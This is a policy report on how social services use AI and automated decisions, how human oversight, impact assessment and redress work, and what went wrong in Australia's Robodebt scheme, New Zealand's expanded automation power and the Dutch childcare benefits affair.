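# Preventing and correcting harm from AI in social services: human oversight, impact assessment and staff skills

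## How AI is used in social services and how agencies guard against harm

Social services are the public programmes that pay benefits, protect children, help people into work and support families in difficulty. Caseworkers are the public employees who handle individual claims and cases, and those with a professional qualification are called social workers. Agencies have long used computers to calculate payments and compare records, and many now also use artificial intelligence (AI). The OECD study *Effective use of AI in Social Security* reports that half of the public employment services in the organisation's mostly rich member countries use AI, most often to match jobseekers with vacancies. In social security, AI is usually used to answer clients' questions, process documents and detect fraud. Finland's social security institution processed more than 16 million attachments with its AI platform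 in 2024. There are also tools that predict homelessness or repeated domestic violence, but few agencies use them routinely.

### Kinds of system

Data matching uses fixed rules, not machine learning, to find discrepancies between records from two sources. An agency might compare the income a claimant declared with the income in tax office records, and open an inquiry if the two differ by more than a set amount. The same inputs always give the same result, so a claimant who knows the rule can in principle check the result. But the rule cannot explain why the records differ. They may cover different periods, or belong to two people with the same name.

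A risk score is a statistical model's numerical estimate of how likely a case is to have a particular outcome, such as an overpayment or a child's removal from home. The model learns which characteristics were associated with that outcome in past cases, and the agency chooses a threshold above which staff take a closer look. A high score therefore reflects how similar cases turned out, not what the claimant did. It also reflects the habits of the people who collected the data. If investigators spent years checking one neighbourhood more closely than others, they will have found more errors there, and the model will tend to give its residents higher scores.

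Generative AI produces text, such as summaries, draft assessments or answers to questions. Its typical faults are fluent but false statements and omissions that nobody notices. These faults matter less when staff can easily check the text. Perron, Goldkind and colleagues (2025), in *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI*, favour tools that answer policy questions by retrieving passages from the official documents, because caseworkers can trace each answer to its source.

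Simpler systems can also do serious damage. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warns that plain statistical methods such as logistic regression can discriminate, which is partly why its *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for a broad legal definition of AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a rule-based tool that supports caseworkers, and suggests that they may over-rely on it because it seems only to apply the law. A handbook from the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, cites a British case in which claimants successfully challenged the automated calculation of Universal Credit, a single payment that combines several benefits. The government conceded that the method was "arbitrary" but argued that a redesign would be too onerous.

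### Where a system touches a case

An AI system's output can determine which claims an investigator opens or which families get a visit. A wrong selection puts an honest claimant under investigation or leaves a child without a visit. Agencies may nonetheless regard selection as mere sorting, since nobody has lost any money at that point.

AI output can also inform a caseworker's decision. Germany's Federal Employment Agency, one of the institutions the OECD studied, uses machine learning to sort job advertisements into categories. Staff see the original advertisement beside the proposed categories, each with a confidence score, and accept, change or reject them. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbots that suggest answers about benefit rules to caseworkers, a use that affects claimants more directly.

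A system makes the decision when its output takes effect without anyone's real involvement, as when software works out whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. A system can also write the record, for example by turning a recorded home visit into case notes. Colleagues and courts may later treat these notes as an account of what happened, so an error in them can affect a decision long after the visit.

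Perron and colleagues rank uses by risk. They place administrative tasks with checkable outputs towards the lower end, and hold that agencies should never automate benefit eligibility or child placement without meaningful human oversight. The ranking is sensible, but its weakness is the word "meaningful", because a system that officially only informs a decision can in practice determine it.

### Why errors weigh more than in commerce

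A benefit claimant misjudged by software usually cannot go elsewhere, as an online shop's customer can, because one agency administers the benefit. Often the same agency also investigates the claim and collects any debt. Claimants also depend on the money. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, points out that the amount of a benefit can affect a person's livelihood and ability to rent or buy a home. If a claimant is evicted because a benefit was wrongly cut, repaying the money six months later does not reverse the eviction.

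A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot see how it was made. The agency or its supplier holds the data and logic behind the decision, so a claimant who knows that a figure is wrong may be unable to show why. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) catalogues disputes over automated benefits by how much of the system's evidence the challengers could see. Challengers in Idaho and Arkansas obtained full access and won changes to the way their states allocated care. Challengers to Indiana's automated welfare system had no access and failed. The pattern has exceptions (California reversed mass lockouts of claimants without opening its system), and courts may order disclosure more readily in cases that are already strong.

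### Safeguards, in the order in which they act

Impact assessment is a structured examination of whom a system may harm, how badly, and what will prevent the harm, carried out before launch and at intervals afterwards. It is the only safeguard that can stop a bad system before it reaches anyone, but it is underdeveloped. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the FRA interviewed developers and users of potentially high-risk AI in public benefits and other fields. It found none that assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Those interviewed looked mostly at data protection, technical performance and business or legal risk.

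An assessment has to draw on people affected by the system, because outsiders misjudge their views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI in welfare decisions than other people were. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

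Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, question, override or stop an automated system. An override is a staff decision that departs from the system's output. The strictest arrangement is a human in the loop, where a person must act on each case before the output takes effect. Agencies sometimes rely on this protection before they have tested it. The German employment agency, for example, rated its job-advertisement tool low-risk because a person decides and nothing is fully automatic. That reasoning is probably fine for job advertisements, but in benefit fraud cases it would treat an untested safeguard as a proven one. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, proposes that agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

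Outcome monitoring means measuring a system's errors and its effects on different groups while it is in use. A caseworker who sees one file at a time cannot detect patterns such as the system flagging single mothers twice as often as it should. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends sampling decision logs at a fixed rate, such as 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It also calls for investigating the root causes of every failure.

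Redress means correcting a wrong decision and repairing its consequences through review, appeal, refund or compensation. In Britain, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists what organisations must offer people after a significant automated decision: information about it, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Green objects that review on request puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to ask. An agency that finds a fault through monitoring can remove this burden by reopening every affected case itself.

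Staff skills affect how well agencies assess, oversee and monitor AI systems and handle appeals. An impact assessment needs people who know how claims go wrong in practice. Oversight needs reviewers who understand both the benefit rules and the system's limits, while monitoring needs someone who can interpret an error rate and has the authority to act on it. Appeals officers must do more than reread the original output to correct an error. The EDPS recommends that agencies train staff, including senior managers, on known failures, test staff periodically without the system's help, and review the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, since an update can make earlier training obsolete. The Council of Europe is also concerned that heavy reliance on AI may, over time, erode the social work skills that oversight requires.

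### What "a human decides" can mean

Agencies often answer criticism of a system by saying that a human makes the final decision. That claim can describe three quite different situations.

Human oversight may mean only that a person formally signs off, and many rules require little more. Of the 41 policy documents that Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Read literally, such rules no longer apply once a person has even a nominal role in the decision. Another 14 stress human discretion, and only seven require human input to be "meaningful".

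Human oversight may mean that the person is able to judge the output, which takes information, training and an open mind. The obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite other available evidence that should prompt doubt. It produces errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no alert appeared. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. Explanations do not always prevent such errors. In another experiment, with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations accompanied by simple, readable explanations made the choice of treatment worse.

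The strength of automation bias in ordinary casework is less certain. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on this bias, of which nine found it and four did not. Many of the positive results came from paid online participants with no stake in the task, while experts doing their own kind of work showed much weaker effects or none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes both automation bias and the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject algorithmic advice even when it is demonstrably better than human judgement. Nobody should therefore assume that caseworkers will always defer to an algorithm or know when they should.

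Finally, "a human decides" may mean that the person has the time and authority to reject the output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, reports that time pressure increased the influence of AI advice on medical professionals' final judgements. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, found that people were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct the AI errors they flagged. A caseworker who must justify every override in writing, but not acceptances, has much the same incentive to accept the output.

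Staff may have formal authority to override an automated system but little freedom to use it. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against benefit recipients from matched income data. Staff could in theory override its notices, but the EDPS recounts that performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. In draft guidance, the ICO asks that reviewers be suitably trained, have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and be involved early enough to change the result. It does not accept occasional spot checks as a substitute, because the unchecked decisions remain automated.

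### A worked example

In an invented example, an agency has 10,000 claims, 300 of which contain an error. A model flags 1,000 claims for review, including 200 of the 300 with errors.

| | Contains an error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that actually have the problem, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The other 800 are false positives, people the system flagged even though their claims are in order. The model missed 100 errors.

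The model does help reviewers find errors. A flagged claim has a 20% chance of containing an error, compared with 3% for a claim picked at random, so reviewers who start with the flags find errors almost seven times as fast. False positives still outnumber true positives four to one because correct claims are so much more common. The model wrongly flags only about 8% of the 9,700 correct claims, but that is about 800 claims. A supplier could truthfully advertise 91% accuracy, since the model sorts 9,100 of the 10,000 claims correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would be 97% accurate.

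Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the 1,000 flags without really looking. They confirm 190 claims that contain an error and 760 that do not, so 760 people lose money or receive a debt they do not owe. Now suppose reviewers check each file properly and judge 95% correctly, both among claims with errors and among those without. They still confirm 190 of the 200 real errors, but they wrongly penalise only 40 of the 800 people whose claims were correct. Proper checking finds the same number of errors and spares 720 people, but it takes more staff time. Reviewing all the files takes 1,000 hours at an hour each, compared with about 83 hours at five minutes each.

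The two offices' records would also differ, with careless reviewers overriding 5% of flags and careful ones 77%. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses the override rate to judge whether oversight is nominal, and the EDPS lists it among the figures an agency should track. The rate means little on its own, because 5% would be about right if 95% of the flags were correct. The careless office will believe this is the case, because its files show 950 of 1,000 flags confirmed. If it retrains the model on those results, it will be training on 760 wrong flags recorded as correct. Only an independent recheck of a sample would reveal that just 20% of the flags are correct.

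To find the 100 missed errors, some of which may be underpayments, the agency has to sample the unflagged claims, where about one in 90 contains an error. Reviewing files one by one also won't show whether some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others. Suppose one group makes 2,000 of the claims and has the same 3% error rate as everyone else, but accounts for 400 of the 800 false positives. Members of that group with correct claims then have about a 21% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 5% for everyone else.

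Appeals would correct some of the careless office's mistakes. If one in ten of its 760 wrongly penalised claimants appealed, and every appeal succeeded, 684 people would still have a wrong decision.

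## Australia's Robodebt: debts raised without staff checks

Robodebt is the common name for a debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Department of Human Services (now Services Australia) paid the benefits and collected the debts, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. A royal commission, the most formal kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

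### How averaging produced debts

Benefit recipients had to report their earnings each fortnight because their payment depended on them, while the tax office had a figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the royal commission, describes how the scheme used the annual figure to check the fortnightly reports. Software spread a person's annual employment income evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they could not, it demanded the supposed overpayment back.

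Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no earnings. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have earned A$1,000 in every benefit fortnight, or A$13,000 in all. The debt is smaller, because it covers only the benefit they would have lost by earning that income. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (a rule made up for this example), they would seem to have been overpaid A$425 each fortnight, and the department would ask for A$5,525 that they do not owe.

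The error in this example comes from averaging a year's income across fortnights, which works only for people with steady earnings. Cleaner data would not have helped, because the annual tax figure is correct to the dollar. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, argues in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging was unlikely to suit the many recipients without standard full-time hours. It suited students particularly badly, since the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The comparison also flagged only fortnights in which the average exceeded the reported income, so it could generate debts but would not reveal underpayments.

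Disproving a debt could be hard because the scheme covered tax years back to 2010–11. Someone who received a notice in 2016 might have needed payslips from a casual job five or six years earlier. The tax office asks people to keep their evidence for only five years, according to independent MP Andrew Wilkie's *Centrelink's forever debts must end* (2025).

Robodebt used data matching, not machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's description of an "extremely rigid" set of business rules that stayed in place until a person changed them. The case still bears on AI because a risk score also infers something the agency doesn't know about a person from something it does. Robodebt's inference was one line of arithmetic that anyone with an old payslip could refute, yet it stayed in use for more than four years. A bad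 inference inside a trained model would be harder to find. With AI, as with Robodebt, an automated notice costs an agency almost nothing to send and may take the recipient days to answer.

### The checks that staff used to make

Before Robodebt, Human Services staff did the checks for under-reported income. A compliance officer examined each file, and the department got through about 20,000 a year, according to the royal commission's account as reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Robodebt raised unlawful debts against roughly 90,000 people a year on average.

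Officials at Human Services designed the new process in late 2014 and early 2015. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, authorised them to develop it further in February 2015, and a Cabinet committee approved it the next month as a budget measure. The government pursued it in the hope of saving billions of dollars, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). It probably could not have saved that much if an officer had to open every file.

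In effect, the scheme gave the officer's job to claimants, who had no training for it and often no records. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's finding that "removing the human element" at the outset was a key factor in the harm. That seems right, although an officer working to volume targets, as Robodebt's staff did, would have confirmed most of the averaged debts. Before 2015, officers protected people by looking at the file before anyone asserted a debt.

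### Warnings that failed to stop it

Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that Cabinet ministers considered in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers while the submission was being prepared.

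By the end of 2016 the scheme was facing public criticism, and some critics suggested it was unlawful. Human Services paused it in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The inquiry was the best chance to end the scheme early, but officials did not mention the 2014 advice when they met the Ombudsman's staff that month. They later handed it over with new advice, and falsely said that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The royal commission judged that the new advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been pressured. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed.

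The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, one of the officials involved, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because the admissible evidence was too weak for a criminal case. The Ombudsman was independent and asked about the right subject, but it relied on the agency for evidence and ended up officially endorsing an unlawful scheme.

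Staff also raised concerns. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that in February 2017 an employee named Taylor, worried that the head of Human Services was being misled, emailed her about a "very dramatic change" in how compliance staff assessed income and calculated debts. It also describes a tax office director's request that July for assurance about how Human Services was using the tax data. In 2018 the department's secretary questioned the scheme's lawfulness with its chief counsel, but the scheme ran for another year.

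The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could overturn a benefit decision, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also counted it among the checks that did not or could not end the scheme. The commission's proposed remedies point to the reasons. It recommended that the agency alert senior officials to legally significant rulings, that the agency's lawyers learn to pay due regard to tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance rulings. Without those arrangements, a claimant could have a debt cancelled while the department went on averaging other claimants' incomes, and those claimants had little chance of learning that the argument had worked.

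The decisive advice came in September 2019, about five years after the first internal warning. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of the averaging breached social security law.

### Returning the money and paying for the harm

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated from averaged income was unlawful. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* records the court's declaration to that effect. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and lawyers filed a class action the same month.

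On 29 May 2020 the government announced that it would refund whatever people had repaid on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a later Ombudsman's report quoted in barnoldlaw (2021). Services Australia then cut the outstanding debts to zero. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government agreed to settle the class action in November 2020. A timeline in The Conversation puts the refunds at A$751 million and the interest on them at A$112 million.

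The first settlement consisted of repayments and interest, according to Austaxpolicy's *Government settles Robodebt class action appeal*, and did not compensate people for the harm the debts had caused. People told the royal commission of their trauma and fear when the notices arrived and debt collectors contacted them. After the commission reported, the claimants' law firm appealed against the settlement with new claims. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland described this as compensation for harm. The Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

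| Step | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds announced in May 2020 | about A$751 million | Money wrongly collected |
| Remaining debts cut to zero | roughly A$1 billion | Money demanded but never collected |
| First settlement, paid out in 2022 | about A$112 million | Interest |
| Second settlement, approved in June 2026 | A$475 million | Harm |
| Costs of the second settlement | up to A$73.5 million | Legal fees and administration |

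The A$1 billion is the difference between the debts raised and the money refunded. Only the A$475 million compensates people for harm. The law firm administering this compensation expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, more than a decade after many of them got their first notice.

Group members also had to register, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who hadn't done so by 6 March 2026 would lose the right to compensation. The administrator later accepted late registrations until 15 May. Green objects that review on request leaves the work to people the decision has already harmed, and that objection applies here too. The class action had about 446,000 eligible members. If the same people qualify for the new money, an equal split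 would give each about A$1,065, but those who registered will get more on average because others didn't.

About 202,000 other members of the class action got nothing from it because they had answered their notices with payslips or bank statements, and the department had then used those documents instead of averaged tax data to recalculate their debts. But many of the new calculations probably relied on a second unlawful method, "income apportionment", which spread the earnings on a payslip across two or more benefit fortnights. In the Parliamentary Library's example, this method makes a correct payment look like an overpayment of A$62.70. Officials had used income apportionment since at least 1991, and it may have affected A$4.4 billion of debts owed by more than 3 million people. In November 2023, two people were serving custodial sentences after convictions in cases affected by the method.

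The government chose to make apportionment lawful retrospectively. It argued that recalculating millions of debts would take billions of dollars from frontline services, and that most of the debts it had recalculated barely changed. This practical argument has some force. Social Services also argued that the method must have been reasonable because it went "largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". That is a poor argument, because Robodebt had just shown that an unlawful calculation can go unchallenged for a long time. The act became law on 4 December 2025, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025). It sets up a reparation payment scheme and does not validate Robodebt's averaging of tax data. The Parliamentary Library found it unclear how this exclusion applies to people whose Robodebt notice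 ended in an apportioned debt.

### What became of the recommendations

Two of the royal commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. The first is to create a consistent legal framework under which people could seek review, agencies would explain their automation in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The second is to give a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness and usability.

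Services Australia, which counts 56 recommendations, says the government has accepted all of them, at least in principle. But the two on automation commit it only to "consider" acting, and it is not clear that either had become law by late 2026. The 2025 act on apportionment, as the Parliamentary Library describes it, contains neither a framework nor an auditor.

The government has made more progress on the failures around the software. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that it has implemented recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Such rules would have made it much harder in 2015 to keep the legal advice from Cabinet. The royal commission also wanted to restore a six-year limit on legal action to recover benefit debts. Wilkie introduced a bill in August 2025 to carry out some of the recommendations, but the Parliament of Australia's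 *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Responding to Robodebt) Bill 2025* (2025) lists it as before the lower house and records no step after that month.

Between April 2022 and July 2024, another automated system, which enforces jobseekers' obligations, unlawfully ended the payments of 964 people. The MP Helen Haines cited this finding by the Ombudsman in Parliament, as recorded in The Australia Institute's *The independent member for Indi, Helen Haines, seconds Andrew Wilkie's bill* (2025). Robodebt affected far more people, but stopping a benefit can do harm faster than a debt notice can.

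### New Zealand's wider power to automate

New Zealand has moved in the other direction, giving its welfare ministry a broad power to automate decisions, meaning to make them without substantial human involvement. Parliament passed the change under urgency on 29 May 2026, and it became law on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). Since 2023 the Ministry of Social Development had held a narrower power, at first only for the treatment of some child support payments. The New Zealand Government's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* extends it to any decision under any legislation the ministry administers, and to assistance programmes with no basis in legislation.

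In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, the Green Party's Menéndez March (2026) called this a deliberate choice to make help harder to get. He also cited Robodebt in the debate. His claim about the government's motives is an opponent's view, and the official papers give a different explanation.

The government's first argument for automation is the volume of work. More than 900,000 people receive the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) estimates that granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. It also argues that automatic grants reach people sooner and spare them a face-to-face application that some find stigmatising. Regular automated reviews should also stop debts and underpayments from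 building up. *Modernising our processes* (2026), from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, says the ministry will automate decisions that follow set criteria and need no discretion, and will not use generative AI. These are present plans, and the clause that widens the power contains no such limit.

Robodebt's designers went ahead despite advice that their method was unlawful, whereas New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development asked Parliament for authority. By then, however, the ministry was already using automated decisions in 33 processes, according to a briefing in its *Specified reports on automated decision making provided to Ministers and LT* (2025). The briefing urged clear legislation to reduce the legal risk. The ministry's *ADM reviews, assessments and complaints* (2025) confirms that its website listed two of these processes in October 2025.

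The safeguards are more substantial than the Greens' statement suggests. The ministry may approve a system only if it controls the system, is satisfied that it is reasonably reliable, and always has a person available to make the decision instead. Staff can replace an automated decision with a more favourable one, and rights of appeal are unchanged. The ministry must also follow a published standard, which now has to cover seven topics, including accuracy, bias and human oversight. The current standard requires testing before launch and regular monitoring afterwards. If the ministry cannot reduce an unintended bias enough, it must involve people in the decision again.

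The standard's requirements for human oversight, however, are a contact point for inquiries, a channel for appeals, and a person to conduct the review. These all apply after the decision, so they are closer to redress than to human involvement in the decision. The law sets the topics the standard must cover. The ministry decides the content and approves the standard itself, though it must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission. Ministry teams check compliance at least every three years. The ministry rejected external review as costly and hard to staff, and said an oversight body for the whole government would be more feasible. Australia's royal commission had recommended that the Australian government consider such a body.

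The Privacy Commissioner welcomed the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about how broad the power was, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). The ministry had not consulted Māori on the specific proposals, although Māori are over-represented among benefit recipients. Its own quality panel rated the latest impact analysis only "partially meets" because consultation had been limited.

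New Zealand's automated decisions most resemble Robodebt when a claimant does not reply. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) sets out one approved use, which covers benefits for people raising orphans and other children whose parents cannot support them. The software continues the payment if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer does not respond by the deadline. A carer who misses the letter therefore loses money, even though the rule is milder than Robodebt's. The software does not invent any income, the ministry normally gives at least 20 working days' notice, and carers can ask for more time.

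The law also changes what happens when a child turns 18 and the caregiver does not answer the ministry's inquiry. Previously, the child stayed on the benefit until the end of the year. Now the software removes the child at 18 unless the caregiver shows that the child is still dependent and in education. The ministry expects to save about NZ$20.5 million over five years. Some of that will be money families were no longer entitled to, and some may come from families who were still eligible but failed to reply. The standard requires monitoring whether the system "continues to produce expected results", but this won't distinguish between the two groups, because removing the child is the expected result for both. The ministry would have to contact a sample of the families who did not reply and find out how many still qualified.

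## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: risk scoring and compensation

The Dutch tax authority kept the manual review that Robodebt removed. From 2013 to 2019, its benefits department used a risk model to pick out doubtful applications, and a caseworker then assessed each one by hand. Parents still ended up with ruinous debts. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the department falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and how the debts led to evictions, unemployment and divorce. The affair became public in 2018. A parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

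Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay a registered provider, and the amount depends on their income. About 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020. The benefits department pays an advance within eight weeks and usually checks much later, so an honest mistake can grow into a large debt before anyone notices. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the department. According to its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, political choices had pushed the department towards fighting fraud from 2011. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

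### How the model chose applications

Each month software calculated draft awards, and the department ran new applications and changes through the model before making payments. Staff had trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It scored each application from 0 to 1, with a higher score the more the application resembled the incorrect examples. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each indicator carried points on a scorecard, and only a combination of indicators could produce a high score.

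In principle, caseworkers examined every application that scored above 0.8, and the department then added the highest-scoring applications below 0.8. The number of people counted as high-risk therefore depended partly on how many files the team could handle. The director said the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, but never enough by itself to trigger a check. The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013, and its records confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. Staff then removed it because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

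The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model did not single out people with two nationalities, contrary to some accounts of the affair. The model treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch, and it did not consider which nationality a foreign applicant had. However, the department unlawfully kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, and its staff used nationality separately from the model when looking for organised fraud.

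The authority judged the nationality indicator unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign parent's entitlement depends largely on lawful residence, which the model never included, and the department could have used less intrusive data. Removing nationality did not make the model neutral, because a 2022 analysis found that another indicator, labelled "age–BSN" after the Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, poor and not Dutch.

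### What the caseworker could see

The caseworker did not know why an application had been selected, because the file did not show the indicators behind the score or their weights. The caseworker could see what the applicant had entered, including nationality, and could phone or write to the parent to ask for evidence. One call might have settled the doubt if the caseworker had known that, for example, the distance to the childcare centre had raised the score. Instead, the caseworker had to check the whole application against the law, knowing only that it had been flagged as suspicious. Amnesty found that the department often did not answer parents who asked which information was wrong or missing.

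The selection also delayed payments to new applicants before anyone opened their files. The benefits department later reviewed a sample of its old cases. The result, published by the upper house of parliament as *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Eerste Kamer, 2024), confirms that new applicants received no money until the manual check was over, so a caseworker's approval could end the delay but not prevent it. People who reported a change kept receiving the old amount in the meantime.

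If a parent did not answer a request for evidence, the law required the department to send a reminder before stopping the benefit. Under some of its procedures, the department stopped the benefit in the same letter as the reminder. In many cases it sent no reminder at all. Of the 221 parents in the model's childcare sample who had not replied fully, only 71 got one.

From 2013 to 2019 the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of these cases. This rate doesn't show that the model was precise, because it measures how often caseworkers applied the department's strict rules against an applicant. It may also include people who had not replied in time. Retraining the model on those outcomes would have built the same strictness into it.

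### The model's share of the harm

Amnesty focuses on the model but calls it a "small but important" aspect of the affair. The compensation office's figures support calling it small. By January 2024 the office had recognised as victims about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people whose applications the model had selected. Even if the model had caused all 5,500 cases, it would account for about one in eight of the more than 43,000 victims recognised to date. The share could be higher, because the office may have recognised more of the selected people since January 2024.

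The Eerste Kamer study also compared how caseworkers treated people selected in different ways. Staff examined 600 childcare files chosen by the model and 600 chosen because the benefit was large. Caseworkers phoned people in the model's cases somewhat more often, sent them more reminders, and marked more of them for manual checks on every future change (233 against 186). The study found no sign that caseworkers treated the model's cases more harshly overall.

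This finding is limited. The department studied itself, although two outside professors checked the study's method. Staff drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each group, so the sample cannot show which method led to more stopped payments. Being treated no worse than other parents also did not mean being treated fairly, because the department was treating all of them too harshly.

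The department also applied the fraud label "intent or gross negligence" to parents it suspected of deliberately giving false or incomplete information, and could then refuse them a payment plan. It did so after 3,085 of the model's 26,054 childcare selections, about 12%, but after fewer than 1% of its rent selections. Childcare debts were probably larger, and in some periods a rule that involved no machine learning applied the label to any parent whose debt was above a certain amount.

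Discrimination also occurred outside the model. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018, and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published the institute's method and results. The institute calculated odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of being selected by another group's. For a rare event such as selection by the model, a ratio of 8 means the first group was roughly eight times as likely to be selected.

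| How the department singled people out | Odds ratio for foreign descent, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Rule selecting large benefits | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Team investigating organised fraud | 16.10 | Programme ended |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The highest ratio belongs to a team of people who often investigated childcare providers. The data protection authority found that in two cases staff had requested details of every applicant with a particular nationality. The ratios are not adjusted for income or family size, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from prejudice. A rule that selects large benefits will tend to select poorer families even if nobody intends it. The institute considered the gaps large enough to presume indirect discrimination, so the department must prove otherwise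 in each case.

The recovery policy made the checks disastrous for parents. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution, could lead to a demand for immediate repayment of a large sum. Amnesty adds that the department had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to recover money whether or not the accusation was right. The courts could have stopped this sooner, but the highest administrative court restored the principle of proportionality only after 2018. Until then, a parent could lose a case over an error that had cost the state very little.

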